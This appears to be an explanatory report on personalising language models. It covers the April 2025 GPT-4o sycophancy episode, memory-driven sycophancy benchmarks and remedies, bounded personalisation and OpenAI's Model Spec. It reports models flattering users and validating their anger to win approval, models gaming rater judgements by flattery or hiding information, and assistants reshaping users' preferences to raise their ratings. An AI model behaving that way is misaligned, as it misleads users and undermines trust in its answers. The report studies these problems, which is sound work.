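Approval from users can also make a model more sycophantic towards everyone. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a GPT-4o update released in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

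The update had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI explained that this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. OpenAI had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

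User approval in testing also contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the update. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, offline evaluations missed the problem and some human testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but users responded well in trials comparing it with the old version.

This was a change to the shared model, and OpenAI's explanation doesn't involve fitting anything to individuals. It still matters for personalisation, because approval from many people can teach a model to agree with users even when those users disagree with one another. Suppose half of a chatbot's users think a certain diet works, half think it doesn't, and all of them give a thumbs-up to replies that take their side. Their feedback about the diet cancels out, but all of it rewards agreeing with the user. A model trained on it would learn to agree with everyone, and a profile would then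 supply the views to agree with.

Personalisation could strengthen this cycle. If replies that use a profile to flatter people earn more approval, and the developer trains the next shared model on that approval, the model will also flatter users who have no profile. To remedy sycophancy, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and add more personalisation features, so that users have more control over how ChatGPT behaves. More control would help people who find flattery annoying, but probably not those who enjoy it.

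### Withholding the profile and other remedies

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out when a task calls for factual correction or disagreement. They didn't test this, but other researchers have tried several ways of limiting the information a model receives or how it uses that information.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 200 questions that test for sycophancy, where a user's stored beliefs might sway the answer, and 100 where the model needs a memory to answer well. Half of the 18 models tested failed more than 97% of the sycophancy questions. This figure overstates the everyday risk, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that caused failures, and counted a question as failed if any of three replies was sycophantic.

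They then passed on only the memories whose wording was similar enough to the question. The strictest filter cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but it also raised failures on the questions that needed a memory from 20% to 97%, so it worked mainly by removing almost all the memories. When a second language model chose the memories instead, failures to use helpful memories rose only from 19% to 27%, but sycophancy barely changed.

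Instructions can also reduce sycophancy. Telling the model to ignore memories unless strictly necessary did this, but it also suppressed useful personalisation. An automatically optimised instruction struck a better balance, which told the model to judge how relevant each memory was and never to treat the user's beliefs or opinions as facts.

Wang and colleagues had models consider, before answering, whether they needed the profile and memories. This nearly eliminated irrelevant personal remarks in some models but was less effective against sycophancy. GPT-5.4-mini's score for resisting sycophancy fell from 99.5 out of 100 without personal information to 20.3 with a profile and memories, and the extra step raised it only to 48.0. The judge scored how far each reply had drifted towards the user's preferences compared with an unpersonalised one, so some harmless changes may also have lowered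 the score.

Hu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they filtered or condensed memories after retrieval. The methods that improved OP-Bench scores most, by up to 20.0%, often made models worse at recalling and using what users had told them, by up to 8.5%. The methods that preserved this ability improved OP-Bench scores by at most 6.7%.

Changing how a system stores memories may be an easier way to reduce sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that extracted memories led to 2.38 times as much sycophancy as the original chat history on science questions, and 1.55 times as much on moral ones. Replacing the extracted memories with summaries of the chats cut sycophancy to 45% and 57% of its previous level. An isolated note such as "thinks vaccines cause autism" may look like an established fact about the world, whereas a summary can keep the doubts and corrections from the chat.

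Withholding profiles from factual questions could also do harm, depending on what the profile contains. A system might treat "Is ibuprofen safe?" as a factual question, and without the profile, the model may give dangerous advice to a user with kidney disease. The system could instead give the model the user's circumstances but not their opinions, although the vaccine example shows that an opinion can also help a model correct a mistake. Jain and colleagues propose comparing the personalised answer with one written without any context, to show when a profile has changed the verdict as well as the wording. This requires generating a second answer, and someone still has to decide which changes are justified.

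None of these methods removes the sycophancy that a model shows without a profile. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that sycophancy rates without a profile ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The models differed from each other much more than profiles changed their rates.

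## Which behaviours a user's preferences should change

A developer who knows that many users like flattery has to decide how a model should handle that preference. One option is bounded personalisation, which lets users shape a model's behaviour only within limits that are the same for everyone. The developer then has to choose those limits and train the model to stay within them.

*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) proposes three tiers of limits, developing an idea from *Personalisation within bounds* (2023). A lower tier can never override a higher one. The highest tier is the law, which rules out content such as incitement to genocide. Within the law, each developer sets its own limits. One might let users create a chatbot that tells "anti-woke" jokes, while another permits only centrist political positions. Users control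 whatever is left, such as style and reading level.

Gârbacea bases the limits of personalisation on who is affected. Style, tone, length and level of expertise mainly affect the user, so the user should decide them. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that harms other people should not depend on anyone's preferences. Value-laden topics, emotionally charged conversations and vulnerable users fall in between. A model may adapt in these cases, but only with safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has inferred about them.

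The argument for bounded personalisation has four premises:

1. Users have authority over matters that mainly concern them.
2. Truthfulness and harm to other people are not such matters.
3. Developers can separate these two kinds of behaviour.
4. A trained model will keep to the limits while it adapts to the user.

### Authority over one's own affairs

Kirk and colleagues connect the first premise to John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be free to do as they like if they harm nobody else. OpenAI (2025) took a similar position in an earlier version of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. The company aimed to give users as much freedom to customise the model as was safe and feasible.

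One objection is that people often want things that are bad for them. Kirk and colleagues point out that the benefits and risks of personalisation are often closely linked. For example, people can come to depend on a very useful assistant or reveal too much to an empathetic one. Kirk and colleagues don't claim that people would, on reflection, endorse the results of fitting a model to their preferences.

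The usual reply is that people's authority over their own lives includes the right to make mistakes. A model can still warn them. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the October 2026 version of the spec about a user who wants to send an angry email. The model can point out that the user might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision.

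This argument supports respecting choices that people make knowingly, but it gives weaker support for acting on preferences that a system infers from clicks. For example, someone who picks the more soothing of two replies late at night hasn't chosen to get soothing replies for the next year.

### Truth as a private matter

The second premise is doubtful when a falsehood affects only the person who hears it. Suppose a retired man writes poems, shows them to nobody and wants his assistant to call them brilliant. It isn't obvious that the answer affects anyone else.

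Gârbacea counts factual accuracy among the behaviours with external effects. This is true of beliefs about vaccines, since a parent's mistaken belief can harm a child. Small distortions can also add up. Kirk and colleagues warn that society becomes more polarised when many people's assistants reinforce their biases. Neither point is a strong objection to an assistant praising poems that a user keeps private.

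OpenAI is more permissive about accuracy than Gârbacea. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that a user can override, but only with an explicit instruction. The man could therefore ask for praise, and the model wouldn't be deceiving him, because he would know that the praise came from his request.

Stored instructions complicate this because users can forget them. A user might write "always be positive about my poems" in his settings, then ask a year later whether the poems are good enough to publish at his own expense. The model could remind him of the instruction before it answers. With that addition, OpenAI's rule seems better than a complete ban for private matters, and Gârbacea's seems better where other people rely on the answer.

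### Separating style from substance

Even if the first two premises are right, the style of an answer often affects what it conveys. Gârbacea lists emphasis among the things a model can safely personalise, but emphasis can mislead. An answer about an operation might describe the benefits in three paragraphs and the risks in one short clause. The patient could come away with the wrong idea even if every sentence were true. A preference for brevity can have the same effect if the model shortens an answer by cutting the warning.

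The problem is worse for a model that learns from choices, because a preference pair records which reply the user chose but not why. If the warmer reply usually also agrees with the user, a per-user term can't separate a taste for warmth from a taste for agreement. A developer could reduce this confusion by fitting the term only to pairs of replies that make the same claims in different styles.

Defenders of bounded personalisation can accept that the boundary is blurred, since laws also draw lines through blurred areas. Gârbacea argues that developers can make their limits legitimate by setting them through open deliberation and letting people contest them. For factual questions, a workable test is whether two versions of an answer would leave their readers with the same understanding of everything that matters to their decision. The test is less useful in politics, where people disagree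 about what matters. Kirk and colleagues leave such cases to each developer, and acknowledge that profit may influence where a developer draws the line.

### How to build the limits in

Whether a model keeps to its limits depends partly on how the developer combines them with the user's preferences. Suppose someone who likes short, confident answers asks how much ibuprofen to take for a bad back. The system drafts three replies and gives each a safety score, which is the same for all users, and a personal score for how well it fits this user's taste. It could add the scores, after multiplying the personal one by a weight, or it could discard unsafe replies before looking at the personal score:

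| Reply | Safety | Personal fit | Sum with a personal weight of 1 | Sum with a personal weight of 4 | Discard if safety is below 0, then pick the best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no warning | −4 | 4 | 0 | 12 | Discarded |
| Short, one-line warning | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 | Chosen |
| Long, detailed warnings | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 | Allowed |

With a weight of 1 on the personal term, the short reply with a warning has the highest sum. Leaving out the warning lowers safety by 6 points and raises fit by 2, so at any weight above 3, such as 4, the weighted gain in fit exceeds the loss in safety and the user gets no warning. A larger safety penalty would raise that threshold, but a large enough personal weight could always exceed it.

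A large weight doesn't always mean a strong preference, because the weight measures the strength of a preference relative to the noise in the user's choices. If two users have the same preference but one chooses half as noisily, that user gets twice the weight. The noisier user might have a weight of 2 and get the warning, while the more consistent one has a weight of 4 and doesn't. If a user always picks the shorter reply, the weight grows indefinitely unless something in the training limits it.

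Under the hard constraint, no personal weight can restore a discarded reply. Gârbacea suggests the same approach for exposure to different viewpoints. The system would satisfy the user as well as it can while meeting a minimum standard of diversity.

A constraint is only as reliable as the safety score. If the system drafts 50 replies, 20 of them unsafe, and the safety check has an independent 2% chance of missing each unsafe reply, there is a 33% chance that at least one passes. If the user's taste favours unsafe replies, the personal score will then rank it above the rest. The constraint also treats a reply that barely passes as equal to a very safe one, so a developer may want to keep a safety term in the sum too.

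A developer can instead start from a model that already behaves safely, train it on the user's preferences, and penalise it for moving away from its starting point, as in RLHF. The ideal result of this training gives each reply a probability proportional to:

starting model's probability × e^(personal reward / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model omits the warning in one out of 1,000 replies, and the user's personal reward is 2 points higher for replies without it. The trained model then omits the warning 0.7% of the time with β at 1, 5% with β at 0.5, and 75% with β at 0.25. Staying close to a safe model therefore makes unsafe replies less likely, but a strong personal reward can still outweigh the penalty.

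The penalty also applies only to prompts in the training data. If a user's choices are all about recipes and travel, the model can stay close to its starting point on those subjects and still drift when someone asks about medicines. Adding safety prompts with the same correct answers to every user's training data would help.

### The personalisation tax

Dong and colleagues tested whether personalising a reward model damages abilities that should have nothing to do with taste. They took a reward model already trained in safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it on individual users' choices, and tested the results on RewardBench, which covers chat quality, reasoning and safety. Performance on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%, a loss they call the personalisation tax.

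How much safety and reasoning suffered depended on the data. They stayed largely stable after training on the choices of the five real raters of Reddit summaries, who mostly agreed with one another. The substantial losses came after training on two synthetic datasets, on which the models became much better at predicting users' choices. One dataset used existing reward models to simulate users, and the other used synthetic users who differed only in the expertise, amount of information and style they wanted.

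The losses on this last dataset are the most troubling for bounded personalisation, because its users disagreed only about matters that Gârbacea would let them control. The model probably became less safe because fine-tuning altered parameters that its safety judgements also depended on, and the new data contained nothing to preserve those judgements.

The experiment probably exaggerates the danger for real users. The synthetic users never contradicted themselves, and in the dataset about expertise and style they disagreed on every pair of responses, so training could change the models more than real people's choices would. Dong and colleagues also tested reward models, not chatbots. A worse reward model will more often score a harmful reply above a safe one, but a chatbot's behaviour would also depend on how the developer used those scores.

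It is also hard to know how much of the loss came from personalising. Dong and colleagues list an ordinary pooled reward model as free of this loss, but in the results they describe, they compare the personal models with the starting model. Any further training can damage earlier abilities, so a pooled model fine-tuned on the same choices would be a better comparison.

PRISM-X compared pooled and personal models trained on the same real ratings, and most of the rise in sycophancy seems to have come from what raters rewarded as a group. But the trial didn't measure safety more generally, and it used only ten personal weights per participant, which can do much less damage than fine-tuning a whole reward model for each user.

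Keeping a model within limits is difficult even without personalisation. In its March 2026 account, OpenAI explains that training can't cover every situation and can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company admits its models still don't fully follow the October version.

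### When knowing the user makes an answer safer

Personal information can also prevent harm. Kirk and colleagues distinguish fitting a model to someone's preferences, such as length and tone, from giving it knowledge about the person, such as their medical history, the laws where they live or how much financial risk they can bear. If a user recovering from an eating disorder asks for a strict diet plan, a plan that would suit many people could harm them, and the model cannot tell this from the request. Recording a phone call without telling the other person is legal in some American states and illegal in others, so a model that knows where the user lives can give safer advice.

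A model can therefore apply the same limits to everyone without giving everyone the same answer. If the shared rule is to warn people about serious risks to them, the model has to give different warnings to people who face different risks.

Some facts about a user call for more caution and others for less. OpenAI adds safeguards for users under 18. A user who claims to be a nurse may want details about dangerous doses that the model would normally leave out, but the model usually can't check the claim. A developer could let unverified information make the model more cautious but require better evidence before making it less cautious. Real nurses would then sometimes get less help than they need.

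Safety can also conflict with privacy. Claude's memory omits health information unless the user opts in, which protects people who don't want a company to store it. But if a user mentions kidney disease in March and asks about ibuprofen in April, the model may no longer have the information it needs to answer safely. Instead of relying on memory, it can ask about kidney problems before it answers.

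### What developers let users change

OpenAI's March 2026 account divides the rules in the Model Spec according to what can override them:

| Type of rule | Example | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | Refusing to help make a bomb | Nothing a user or outside developer writes |
| User-level default | Truthfulness and objectivity | An explicit instruction |
| Guideline | Tone and style | An explicit instruction or an implied preference |

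A user can ask the model to insult them as a joke, because the rule against abuse has a low level of authority. OpenAI argues that the model's truthfulness and objectivity should not drift without the user noticing, and that requiring users to ask explicitly for any change keeps it visible.

The October revision keeps this structure. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it organises the guidance around five underlying values: being faithful to what people intend, avoiding harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to choose for themselves, and acting with care. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style rules so that style can adapt to people's preferences. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can still ask the model to take a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't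 assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. The revision adds several pages on using past chats and memories, which the model should not overgeneralise from or use to override the details of a request.

OpenAI's limits therefore depend on the kind of evidence as well as the kind of behaviour. A model could learn from someone's clicks that they like informal replies, but it should not learn that they want one-sided answers about tax policy, even if that would predict their choices better.

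Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude with OpenAI's emphasis on principles and rules for action. Explicit rules help users predict which instructions will work, but a model with good judgement may cope better with cases that no rule anticipated.

Microsoft published its own draft AI code of conduct in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and requires a model to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. This is a constraint that no amount of usefulness to the user can outweigh. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

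### Preferences that the assistant has shaped

In the argument for bounded personalisation, a user's preferences exist before the assistant responds to them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study what happens when the assistant can change those preferences. In their model, a user's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, determines how the user rates each of the assistant's actions, but the actions can also change that state.

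In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing one would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who wants more. He would rate the first at −100 and each later one at +100. If doing nothing counts as 0, the total is −100 after one conspiracy theory, 0 after two and +100 after three. An assistant that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings over three or more steps will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist, although he objected at the start.

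Using only a user's initial ratings can cause a different problem, which Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. They imagine a therapy chatbot trained on a personal reward model of a user called Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the model is fitted. The chatbot may encourage those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Refitting the reward model later might not help, because by then Charlie could sincerely give the same answers.

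Because a model can influence a user's preferences in this way, fitting their later choices well is weak evidence that it has served them. Suppose a user picks the more agreeable of two replies 60% of the time in January. The assistant learns this and starts agreeing with everything. By June the user is used to agreement and picks the agreeable reply 90% of the time. The accuracy of the rule "this user prefers agreement" has risen from 60% to 90% because the user has changed, without the assistant learning anything new about them.

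Satisfaction is weak evidence, for the same reason. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant learns in training that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than encouraging better habits. Alice ends up eating badly but truly satisfied, which might have horrified her at the start.

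A better test would randomly assign users to a personalised or an unpersonalised assistant, then compare how the two groups' preferences change over the same period. Carroll and colleagues similarly define influence as a departure from how someone's preferences would have developed without the system. PRISM-X avoided this problem because, before the trial, its participants had never used the models fitted to them, but that also means it can't show how months of use would affect their preferences.

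Such a test could show that an assistant had changed people, but not whether the change was bad. A good tutor also changes what students enjoy. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose judgement should count, and find a flaw in each:

| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | Rewards making the user easier to please |
| The user at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
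| The user at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| The user as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that |
| The user at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how their preferences develop | May permit little more than doing nothing |
| The user's immediate reaction only | Can still reward clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
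| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every possible version of the user, each of whom must be at least as well off as without the system | May permit only doing nothing |

Standard RLHF has been compared to using the user's judgement at the end, because raters judge replies after reading them. A model can then get high ratings by flattering the rater or hiding information.

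Limits on particular replies don't prevent this kind of influence, since an assistant could gradually change someone's views through tone and emphasis alone. Gârbacea suggests that systems should expose people to diverse views and learn their preferences about their own preferences, such as a wish not to end up in a filter bubble. OpenAI has publicly committed not to optimise responses for revenue, or for time on its products that doesn't benefit the user. That removes one motive for shaping people's preferences, but training on users' approval could still reward doing so.

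Pooled models can influence people too. Abdulhai and colleagues found that extensive use of language models increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions by nearly 70% (*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 2026, cited by Gârbacea).
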